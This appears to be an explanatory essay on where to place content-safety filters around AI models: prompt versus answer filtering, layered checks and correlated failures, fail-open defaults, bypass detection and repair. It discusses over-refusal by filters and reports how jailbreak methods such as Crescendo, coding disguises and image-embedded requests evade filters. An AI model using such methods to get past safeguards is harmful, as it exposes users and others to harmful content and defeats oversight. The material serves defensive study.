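Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to highly harmful. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once, with no other filter running. People rated the severity of every prompt and answer, and judged whether each answer was relevant. The filter, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, rates text on the same severity scale. It blocked anything it rated medium or high, and the researchers applied the same cut-off to the human ratings to decide which texts were harmful.

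They compared the positions on two measures. A turn is one prompt and whatever the user gets back.

- *Usefulness = turns that end in a safe, relevant answer / all turns*
- *Harmful Exposure = turns that show a harmful answer / all turns*

A blocked turn counts towards neither rate, so a service that blocked everything would score 0% on both. The last two columns of the table show the published rates as numbers of turns.

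| Filter on | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Turns blocked | Blocked turns with a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts | 47.84% | 1.28% | 622 | 41 |
| Answers | 85.68% | 2.40% | 120 | 26 |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 651 | 65 |

Checking answers was far more useful than checking prompts, but less safe. Of the 46 harmful answers the models wrote, users would have seen 30 with the filter on answers and 16 with the filter on prompts.

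Surprisingly, the filter missed more when it checked the harmful answers themselves than when it checked the prompts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it suits short, prompt-like text, and the answers averaged 205 words while the prompts averaged 19. They also repeated the comparison with both cut-offs raised to high severity, and the published rates imply that the filter then stopped none of the seven answers that people had rated high. A filter built for long answers might do much better, so the 2.40% reflects this particular filter as much as its position in the pipeline.

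### Most blocked prompts would have got a safe answer

The input filter blocked 622 turns to prevent 30 harmful answers, while the output filter blocked 120 to prevent 16. Hu and colleagues think the difference arises because modern models already refuse or safely handle most harmful requests. Their labels fit this explanation, since people rated 618 of the prompts harmful and 581 of those received a safe answer.

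A better input filter would hardly have helped. Even if it had made no mistakes and blocked exactly those 618 prompts, the 581 safe answers would still have been lost, so usefulness could have reached only 49.8%. Users would also have seen nine harmful answers to harmless prompts. In one conversation, the prompt was only a statement that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, but GPT-4 described the injuries in such detail that its answer was rated medium for violence.

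*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) supports the explanation with a test of 600 public prompts on six models, in which 86.6% of harmful prompts got an answer less harmful than the prompt. The paper gives a similar figure for a larger set of conversations, but that set's counts exactly match those of Hu and colleagues' benchmark, so it is probably not independent evidence.

The gap in Usefulness depends heavily on what counts as useful. A turn counts if the model refuses a harmful request but explains why and suggests something safer, but not if the filter blocks the same request with a standard message. The input filter blocked only 15 more harmless prompts than the output filter did, so most of the 473 useful turns it lost began with a harmful prompt. A thoughtful reply is much better than a standard message for someone who writes about suicide, but the type of refusal makes little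 difference for someone who wants help with a weapon.

Moving the filter from the prompt to the answer still helped users with harmless prompts, though by much less than 38 percentage points. The filter blocked 6.5% of their prompts when it checked prompts and 4.1% of their turns when it checked answers. Using it in both positions blocked 10.3%.

### Public prompts and live traffic

About half the benchmark's prompts were harmful, a much larger share than an ordinary service receives. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection in which people had labelled 13% as toxic. GPT-5 wrote the answers, a small open classifier served as the filter, and language models graded the results.

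| Filter on | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Turns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.79% | 1.33% | 0% |
| Prompts | 84.31% | 0.28% | 12.84% |
| Answers | 92.55% | 0.62% | 4.07% |
| Both | 83.20% | 0.19% | 14.04% |

The order is the same on both measures, but the gap in Usefulness between prompts and answers shrinks to about 8 points. This filter had trained on roughly half of the prompts, but leaving those out didn't change the order.

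The researchers also replayed two days of production traffic, 150,454 inputs, to see what would happen if a service that checked both prompts and answers stopped checking prompts. At the published rates, blocked turns would fall from about 224 to 172, and blocks of harmless prompts from 178 to 140. Harmful answers shown would rise from about 118 to 120. An automatic grader decided what counted as harmful, because privacy rules barred anyone from reading the conversations, and a difference of two answers is too small to trust. The replay mainly shows that removing the prompt check makes little difference in ordinary traffic, since it would spare only about one turn in 2,900 from a block.

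### Choosing a position for a given ceiling

Neither position wins on both measures, so Hu and colleagues propose that the operator first set a ceiling on Harmful Exposure. The operator discards every arrangement above the ceiling and picks the most useful one that remains. On the 1,250 conversations, the choice would be

- 2.40% or higher: check answers
- from 1.28% up to 2.40%: check prompts
- from 0.96% up to 1.28%: check both
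- below 0.96%: none of the three is good enough

On ToxicChat, the same boundaries fall at 0.62%, 0.28% and 0.19%.

Suppose an operator with traffic like the benchmark's sets a ceiling of 2%. The output filter lets slightly too many harmful answers through, so the operator has to check prompts instead. This prevents 14 more harmful answers but loses 473 useful ones, about 34 for each. If the operator then lowers the ceiling to 1%, it has to check both prompts and answers. That prevents another four harmful answers and loses another 25 useful ones, about six for each, so most of the lost useful answers come from the switch to checking prompts.

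The boundaries are approximate. Thirty harmful answers in 1,250 turns is a rate of 2.4%, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.69% to 3.41%, so checking answers might not meet a 2.5% ceiling. An operator also has to measure the rates on its own traffic, because they will be higher on a benchmark full of harmful prompts.

More seriously, the rule compares only three settings. An operator can change the filter's threshold as well as its position, and at some more lenient threshold the input filter's Harmful Exposure would presumably reach 2.40% too. Hu and colleagues don't report how useful it would be at that point, so an operator with a 2.40% ceiling can't make the comparison they need. The rule also suits chat better than assistants with tools, which may act before there is any answer to check.

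### Rewriting a flagged answer

When an output filter flags an answer, the system can replace the answer instead of ending the turn. Hu and colleagues tried this, using activation probes to classify the request by topic and by whether it calls for a safe rewrite or an explained refusal. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then writes the replacement. The original filter checks the new text once and blocks the turn if it flags that too.

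The filter had flagged 120 of the 1,250 answers. The system sent 37 for rewriting and 83 for refusal, and 117 of the replacements passed the second check. People judged all 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, slightly higher than with no filter, because the system had replaced some harmful answers with safe ones. On ToxicChat, usefulness rose from 92.55% to 95.99%.

Harmful Exposure didn't change in either test. The filter had not flagged any of the 30 harmful answers that users saw in the first test, so the system did not replace them. Rewriting makes false positives less damaging, but it doesn't help when the filter misses a harmful answer.

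The extra step took about half a second on average for a flagged answer when probes did the sorting, and almost 14 seconds when language models did it. Neither figure includes the time to write the original answer or run the filter.

Only 16 of the 120 flagged answers were harmful, so the system mostly replaced harmless ones. In one case, a user had claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are less intelligent, and the original answer rebutted this in detail with evidence about education and economic opportunity. The filter flagged that answer, so the user would instead have received a short refusal citing a policy against stereotypes, and both responses count as useful.

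Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 of the replacements. The refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326 in the answers they replaced. In some conversations related to self-harm, the replacement left out a hotline or other crisis resources that the original answer had included. The surviving records don't show how often this happened. A person in danger could miss the most important part of the answer, and the turn would still be counted as a success.

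The way the researchers tuned the system may help to explain such losses. For ToxicChat, they improved the rewriting instructions by maximising

*reward = 0.6 × passes the filter + 0.3 × relevance + 0.1 × harmlessness*

with penalties for empty, harmful or evasive text. Most of the reward comes from getting past the filter, and vague wording is a good way to do that. Nothing in the formula specifically rewards keeping a phone number. An operator could have ordinary software add crisis information after the second check, so that it doesn't depend on the rewriter.

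Rewriting can also hide a false positive, because the user may never learn there was a better answer. Anthropic's switch to a weaker fallback model hid false positives in the same way.

### Does the order hold for other filters and models?

Meta ran a similar comparison two years earlier with Llama Guard 3, a filter trained on both prompts and answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), checking English prompts cut policy violations by 76% and raised false refusals by 95%, relative to the model alone. Checking answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by only 25%. Using both checks cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%.

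Llama Guard 3 therefore protected almost as well when Meta moved it from prompts to answers. In six of the seven other languages tested, checking answers prevented at least as many violations as checking prompts, and in all seven it caused far fewer false refusals. This suggests that the weaker protection in Hu and colleagues' tests came partly from using filters that suited prompts better than answers. A filter's performance in one position is a poor guide to its performance in the other. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested whether adding retrieved documents changed filters' verdicts. GPT-oss-20B was the second most robust filter on prompts but the least robust on answers.

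In other tests, answer checks also blocked honest users less often than prompt checks did. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) found that Llama Guard wrongly refused 2% of borderline cybersecurity requests when it checked only answers, and 10% when it checked prompts as well. The filters in *PGuard* (2026) stopped 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text prompts on average, but 2.32% to 2.80% of answers.

The advantage of filtering the answer should be smaller with a model that rarely refuses, because far fewer of the harmful prompts blocked by a prompt filter would have produced harmless answers. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), a small Qwen model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. One of the researchers read 40 of those answers and found 34 of them harmful. If that share holds for the rest, about 62% of the harmful prompts produced a harmful answer, compared with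 6% in Hu and colleagues' benchmark.

Putting a commercial classifier called Jev on the prompts cut the share of harmful prompts answered to 2.4%, but raised the refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. A mixed arrangement blocked only the highest-scoring prompts and checked the answers to those with middling scores. This lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 4.0%, but the model answered 5.6% of the harmful ones.

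The apparent benefit of checking answers disappeared when the researchers raised the threshold of the plain input filter so that it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same share as the mixed arrangement. At that setting, the model answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts, fewer than it did under the mixed arrangement. Retuning the mixed arrangement lowered its share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%. However, the two did equally well on prompts held out of the tuning, and the retuned mixed arrangement no longer checked answers at all.

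Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested no setup that checked every answer, so their result doesn't contradict the order that Hu and colleagues found. Their measure also puts answer checks at a disadvantage, because it counts any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, even a safe one. But their result shows that a threshold can produce a difference that looks like an effect of position.

### When users try to get past the filter

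The annotators in Hu and colleagues' study weren't trying to defeat safety controls, but *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate attacks. It ran ten published jailbreak methods on seven models, starting from 417 harmful requests, and recorded how often several filters flagged the prompts and the answers. The table shows some of the results for an earlier version of Llama Guard.

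| Attack | Model | Harmful answers with no filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task | GPT-4o | 71% | 39% | 85% |
| AutoDAN, an automatic search for prompts | Mistral-7B | 98% | 67% | 81% |
| TAP, another automatic search | Mistral-7B | 98% | 87% | 69% |
| Crescendo, a conversation that escalates gradually | GPT-4o | 43% | 95% | 11% |

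The last column covers all answers, including harmless ones from failed attacks, so a low figure isn't always bad. It clearly is for Crescendo, where the filter flagged 11% of answers although 43% were harmful, which means it missed at least about three quarters of the harmful ones. Against the coding disguise, the filter did far better on answers than on prompts, perhaps because the model had to undo the disguise to help.

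Whether the filter works better on the prompt or the answer therefore depends on the attack method, which an attacker can choose. The attacks in this test were designed to beat models, not filters. Someone who knew which text the filter checked could choose a method more likely to get past it.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that two text-only input filters blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none when the same words arrived as a picture. An output filter could at least have read the model's written reply, but the study applied these filters only to the input.

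In the same study, the model's own refusals remained important under attack. When attackers disguised their requests as text that the filter could read, the filter accounted for only 41% to 45% of refusals, and the model for the rest. A service that checks only answers relies even more on the model's refusals.

Anthropic's 2025 tests come closest to comparing the two positions against skilled human attackers. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled prompts from people who knew how the system was arranged and had been trying to break the company's two classifiers. About 14% of these attacks succeeded against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The researchers didn't test the output classifier alone, so the figures don't show which position works better.

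The attackers had also been working against both classifiers at once. If the operator checks only the answer, attackers can ask openly and put all their effort into making the answer look harmless, a tactic that Cunningham and colleagues saw in later tests. In none of these studies could attackers adapt to a filter that checked only answers, so the 2.40% that Hu and colleagues measured could be much higher with users who know where the filter is.

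## Do several checks protect better than one?

An operator can't know in advance whether an attacker will disguise the question or the answer, so the obvious precaution is to check both. Suppose the shop's prompt filter misses 10% of attacks and its answer filter misses 20%. If the answer filter's chance of missing an attack doesn't depend on what the prompt filter did, the two fail independently, and the share of attacks that gets past both is

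*0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02*

or 2%. But if the answer filter misses every attack that the prompt filter missed, 10% still gets through and the answer filter adds nothing. It could also catch all of them, and then nothing would get through. The rule that covers every case is

*share past both = share past the prompt filter × share of those that also gets past the answer filter*

A published miss rate is an average over all attacks, including the ones the prompt filter would have stopped, so it doesn't give the last number.

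Two checks have correlated failures if a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely. This can happen even if they share no code or training data, because some attacks are harder for both to catch. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and neither the prompt filter nor the answer filter misses any of them. On the hard half, the prompt filter misses 20% and the answer filter 40%, so their overall miss rates are 10% and 20%. Even if their misses are independent within the hard half, both filters miss 8% of it, which is 4% of all attacks. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict only 2%.

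### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers argued about this arithmetic long before chatbots existed. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that separate authors would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that cost confined the method mostly to safety-critical systems, and that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

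Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

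Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

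Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when a computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. That omission made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first version also failed. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared ones occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

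Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once, so multiplying the failure rates would have overstated the improvement by a factor of roughly 40.

### Was the experiment fair to the method?

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

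Avizienis objected that the experiment measured a "casual programming process", not the disciplined method developed at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the method and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for life-critical systems, but doubted that more testing would remove the shared faults, since people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. In a later comparison using eight versions of a program, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the correlated failures.

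The objection with the most data was that UCLA's later experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, which is what matters, and that the UCLA team hadn't tested for such failures. They added that UCLA's specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same design. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined how different faults led to failures on the same input in the 27 programs.

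The best reason to believe the result is that another group repeated it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs in this experiment didn't fail independently either, but groups of three again did much better than single programs, failing about 0.02% of the time instead of 0.6%.

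Knight and Leveson claimed only that their programs didn't fail independently, and said explicitly that this didn't make the method useless. Applying their result to safety filters requires some caution, because a launch program has a correct output for every input, while people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. But radar echoes arrive at random, whereas a jailbreaker searches for the cases that most filters miss, so correlated failures should matter more for filters.

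### Twelve answers that passed both checks

The study that moved one filter between the prompt and the answer allows a small test of the same assumption. The models wrote 46 harmful answers. According to Hu and colleagues, 16 of these would have reached the user with the filter on prompts, 30 with it on answers and 12 with it on both. If the misses were independent, the expected number past both would be

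*46 × (16/46) × (30/46) ≈ 10.4*

This expected number is calculated from the published rates, and Hu and colleagues do not report it. The difference between 12 and about 10 is too small to prove correlation, because independent checks with 16 and 30 misses would let 12 or more through about one time in four.

The public ToxicChat test gives slightly stronger evidence in the same direction. Of 75 harmful answers, 16 passed the prompt check, 35 passed the answer check and 11 passed both. If the two checks were independent, about 7.5 would be expected to pass both, and 11 or more would do so about 4% of the time. Some correlation would not be surprising, since Hu and colleagues used the same filter for both checks.

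The answer check stopped a smaller share of the harmful answers that the prompt check let through than of harmful answers overall. In the first test it stopped 4 of those 16 (25%), compared with 35% of all harmful answers. On ToxicChat it stopped 5 of 16 (31%), compared with 53% overall. Adding the answer check therefore still helped, but less than its overall score suggested.

None of this covers deliberate attacks. Twelve harmful answers in 1,250 turns is about 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those twelve cases can reuse it and look for others like it. The attacker's success rate depends on whether such cases exist and how long they take to find, not on how rare they are among other people's prompts.

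### False alarms add up

Each added check is another chance to block a harmless request. How often harmless requests are blocked depends on how the operator combines the checks' verdicts. Suppose the shop's two filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks that get through | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter alone | 10% | 1% |
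| Answer filter alone | 20% | 1% |
| Block if either flags | 2% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag | 28% | 0.01% |

Most layered systems block content if either check flags it. Sweden's state railways were similarly cautious: they ran two separately written control programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs' outputs differed. A cascade follows the last rule in the table, so its low-compute first check has to be oversensitive.

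Under the "either" rule, the operator wants the two checks to miss different harmful answers but raise false alarms on the same harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues' first test found the opposite. Three quarters of the harmful answers that passed the prompt check also passed the answer check. One check blocked 41 harmless prompts and the other blocked 26, but together they blocked 65, so only two prompts triggered both. On ToxicChat the two checks shared 21 false alarms, but adding the prompt check to the answer check still raised the number of harmless prompts blocked from 81 to 170.

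False alarms accumulate as the operator adds layers. Five independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges would together block 4.9% of them. To keep the total at 1%, the operator would have to limit each check to about 0.2% by raising its threshold, and each would then miss more attacks. A fair test of layering therefore compares the five checks with one good check allowed the full 1%, and the five will not necessarily catch more attacks.

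### Three layers in an image generator

Image generators offer a better test, because one check reads the words of the request and another examines a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how many harmful images each check would have caught. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce images that break its rules, and an automatic grader decided which images did. The model has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about requests first and tries to make harmful ones safe. Thinking mode produced so few harmful images that OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

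| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Missed by the prompt check | 156 | 242 |
| Missed by the image check | 87 | 107 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected past both if independent | 20 | 56 |

The two checks were much closer to independent than the 27 programs were. In standard mode, the excess of 27 over 20 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and in thinking mode there is almost no excess. The prompt check caught 60 harmful images in standard mode that the image check missed, so it helped even though the image check was better on its own.

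The model's failures and the checks' failures are correlated. Thinking mode cut the share of harmful images by more than two thirds, but the checks then missed 12.5% of those that remained, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. The share of all images that were harmful and would have reached the user was therefore almost the same, at about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. If the checks had still missed only 3.9%, about 18 harmful images would have got through in thinking mode instead of 58.

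A likely reason is that the model turned the obvious requests into safe pictures and left the difficult ones for the checks, as in the example with easy and hard attacks. But thinking mode also differs in other ways, such as searching the web, and repeated runs may have counted the same few difficult prompts several times.

The grader could hide another correlation. It combined ten judgements of each image, which removes random slips but not a blind spot all ten share. If the grader and the image check overlook the same kind of harm, those images count as safe and never enter the table. The card also gives no false alarm rate, so we don't know how often the second check flags harmless images.

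OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes an added check that analyses an uploaded picture together with the requested edit, since either may look harmless alone. It reports final outcomes by subject, without separating the prompt check from the image check. These are three of the categories for the model called Sunburst.

| Subject of the prompts | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown |
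|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

How much the model and the checks each contributed to safety depended on the type of content. With sexual content, the model rarely produced a safe image, and the checks stopped nearly all the unsafe ones. With wrongdoing, the model's output was usually safe, but the percentages imply that the checks stopped only about 25 of the 32 prompts for which it wasn't. An operator who knew only the overall figure, 1.09%, couldn't tell which layer needed improvement.

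Rates this low still matter at OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a total of 4 billion images a week. If one request in 100,000 were like those in the September test, and 1.09% of them succeeded, people would receive about 440 harmful images a week.

A model that softens its output also provides some protection after the filters have failed. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared two other image generators on a public set of risky prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which tends to modify prompts to make the images safer, gave safe results 52% of the time. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 gave safe results 40% of the time. It tended either to block a request or to let it through unchanged, so the images that got past its filters were often highly toxic.

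### What makes two checks fail differently?

Buying two filters from different companies isn't enough. The 27 programs had different authors, structures and algorithms, and many still failed together.

Several checks protect more reliably when they examine different information. Zhang and colleagues' two text filters both missed every harmful request that arrived as a picture. One of the filters had caught every harmful request sent as text, so multiplying their miss rates would suggest that nothing could pass both. A third text filter would presumably have missed the pictures too, but a check that reads pictures could at least have examined them.

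Combining checks that use different methods also helps, as when Cunningham and colleagues paired a classifier with a probe. The methods can differ even more if one layer doesn't judge meaning at all, as with Content Security Policy or a database account limited to one customer's orders. But this kind of layer only covers harmful actions, so it can't replace a second check for harmful answers.

Training data is a less visible source of shared errors. Filters trained on the same public collections have the same gaps, and if the same language model labels the examples, the filters can learn its mistakes too. A written policy can also cause shared errors. If a company's policy omits a kind of harm, every filter trained on that policy is likely to miss it. Knight and Leveson recognised that a flawed specification could cause shared faults, though they had carefully corrected theirs beforehand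 and didn't think it caused the ones they found.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways in which supposedly separate parts could fail together and then changing the design. An operator can do much the same by collecting the attacks that got past the existing checks and testing a proposed new check on those. A filter with a mediocre overall score may be the better choice if it catches attacks that the existing checks miss.

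Operators can test whether two checks fail independently only when there are enough misses to study. If each check misses one attack in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same attack one time in a million, and an operator would need several million test attacks to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, and they found the arguments for assuming it without experiments too weak. Safety filters have the added problem that the next attack may not resemble any of the several million used in testing.

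## What happens after a check is beaten or stops working?

An operator who can't measure how often two checks will miss the same attack has to plan for cases where both do. A filter can also fail without an attack, by crashing or taking too long to reply.

### When the filter doesn't answer

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI filters, the service fails open: a request "still completes without content filtering" if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply carries the same success code as a filtered one, and the only sign of trouble is an error entry in the filter's results, which Microsoft tells developers to look for. If the shop's programmer forgot to check for it, customers would see unfiltered answers without anyone at the shop knowing.

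Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar default for Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for Google's Gemini models. If Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't operate in the region, the platform processes the request without screening it. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened text. The platform still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions. Oddly, this means a request fails if the region lacks the operator's chosen filter settings but goes through if the region lacks the filter altogether.

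OpenAI's guardrails library also carries on by default when a check can't run, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" meant nearly the opposite, denying access by default. In OpenAI's version, a check that couldn't run returns the same value as one that found nothing wrong. An invalid model name in the settings can cause this. Unlike a crash, that fault doesn't go away on its own, so the check could fail on every request for months while the application treated them all as safe.

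Some products fail closed by default. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business applications, offers a policy that sends text to Amazon's filters and rejects the request if they fail or take longer than five seconds. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, supports filters with opposite defaults. *Vigil Guard* fails closed, while *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* has a 30-second time limit and fails open. Operators can change all three defaults, but one who swaps filters may unintentionally change what happens in an outage.

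### Who pays for an outage?

Suppose the shop's filter goes down for an hour. Using the earlier invented figures of 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, about 4,167 messages arrive in that hour and about four are harmful. If the assistant fails open, those four reach the model unchecked. If it fails closed, more than 4,100 harmless messages go unanswered, roughly 1,100 for each harmful one the filter would have caught.

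Most shops would probably fail open on those figures, at least for product questions. But failing closed hurts customers who need help and the shop that loses their business, while failing open may hurt people outside the conversation, who had no say in the decision. The figures also hold only if harmful messages keep arriving at their usual rate. An attacker who can cause an outage, or recognise one, may send far more than four.

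Failing closed also makes the whole service less reliable. If the model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time and break down independently, the assistant can answer only when both are working:

*0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998*

If a generative system and its safety check are each available 99.9% of the time, and the system stops whenever the check does, adding the check raises the system's downtime in a 30-day month from about 43 minutes to 86. Each further check of the same reliability adds nearly 43 more. A company that sells filters therefore has a commercial reason to let them fail open, which means that requests go through unchecked when a filter stops working.

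Because Azure marks unfiltered answers, the shop's software could show the ones about kettles and hold back any cancellation until the filter recovers. It could also save the unfiltered answers and check them afterwards, so staff would at least know which customers to contact.

### Noticing a bypass

A working filter that misses an attack doesn't report an error, so someone has to find the miss in the logs. David C advises developers to work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want, and what normal activity looks like. They can then log enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may include all of the model's inputs and outputs and its use of tools and other programs.

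The shop should probably also record whether each filter ran, along with its score, version and threshold. If staff discover a new attack, they can then search for similar messages that passed. Filters don't always keep such a record by default. For example, the command that turns on Model Armor for a whole project starts it in a mode that inspects text without blocking it, and Google Cloud notes that operators have to enable logging to view the results. Running the command alone would therefore be of little use.

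Failed attempts are a useful early sign because, as David C points out, attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

*average number of failures before the first success = (1 − p) / p*

Only 0.4% of individual attempts worked against the model that Guo and colleagues retrained, so an attacker would fail an average of 249 times before succeeding if the attempts were independent. Real attackers learn as they go, so a skilled attacker may need far fewer tries. Even 20 failures would give the operator a chance to step in before the attack worked.

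One flag is weak evidence because most of the shop's flags are false alarms, but several flags from the same customer are stronger evidence. Suppose 5,000 honest customers each send 20 messages a day, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the messages, independently of one another. It would flag about 1,000 messages a day, but only about five customers would trigger it three or more times, few enough for staff to review their conversations.

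The errors won't really be independent, because the woman whose kettle exploded may mention it in every message. A person should therefore read the conversation before the shop closes an account. Microsoft says that Azure's abuse monitoring takes into account how often its filters flag a customer's traffic and how severe the flagged content is, and that authorised employees may then review the flagged text and correct the classification.

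Failures at the point of use can reveal even more. The shop's assistant has no good reason to request another customer's order, so a refused request is either a mistake or a sign that someone is manipulating the model. Refused requests can also help catch the dishonest seller, who never messages the assistant.

When Anthropic activated stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in May 2025, it supplemented its live classifiers with offline classifiers, a bug bounty and threat-intelligence partnerships to find universal jailbreaks quickly. An offline classifier examines finished exchanges. Because no user is waiting for it, it can use a slower model or compare conversations that each look harmless on their own.

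### The cost in privacy

A filter can check a message without storing it. Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering. But to find a pattern across several days, someone has to keep at least part of the record, and full conversations may contain addresses, medical details or business secrets. A thief who got into the shop's logs could find all of these in one place.

Under a rule published in June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic normally doesn't keep their text, could keep those terms only for earlier models. Willing (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, that businesses objected because the rule made the best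 models hard to use with sensitive information.

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it said would eventually combine the privacy of zero retention with monitoring for misuse. The headline on Willing's article was slightly overstated, because Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still required 30 days of retention for Fable 5.1 unless the company had authorised an exception. OpenAI had announced its own system in August, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

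A shop could reduce its privacy risk by deleting the text of conversations after a few weeks and keeping scores and refused tool calls for longer. It could still spot a customer who repeatedly triggered the filter, but it couldn't later find out what the assistant had told him.

### How long does a repair take?

The damage from a bypass depends on how long it goes unnoticed as well as how long the repair takes. If a bypass produces *r* harmful answers a day, the operator takes *D* days to notice it and *R* more days to repair it, then

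*harmful answers = r × (D + R)*

Suppose *r* is 3. The table compares a filter that takes one day to repair with a model that takes 60.

| | Filter repaired in 1 day | Model repaired in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed after 2 days | 9 | 186 |
| Noticed after 90 days | 273 | 450 |

A quick repair prevents most of the harm only if the operator also notices the failure quickly. An operator that keeps conversations for 30 days and notices the failure after 90 has also lost the text of the first 60 days.

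The fastest repair is to change a setting, such as the filter's threshold. A stricter threshold can take effect at once but produces more false positives. Adding the attack's wording to a list of blocked phrases is almost as fast but won't stop a reworded attack. Retraining the filter on many versions of the attack takes longer but should catch more variations. None of these repairs requires a new version of the generative model, but changing the model's trained behaviour usually does.

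Anthropic used the faster route twice in the summer of 2026. It brought Fable 5 back in July with a new classifier for a known jailbreak, then loosened the model's biology safeguards in August. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers may also change in response to feedback and real use.

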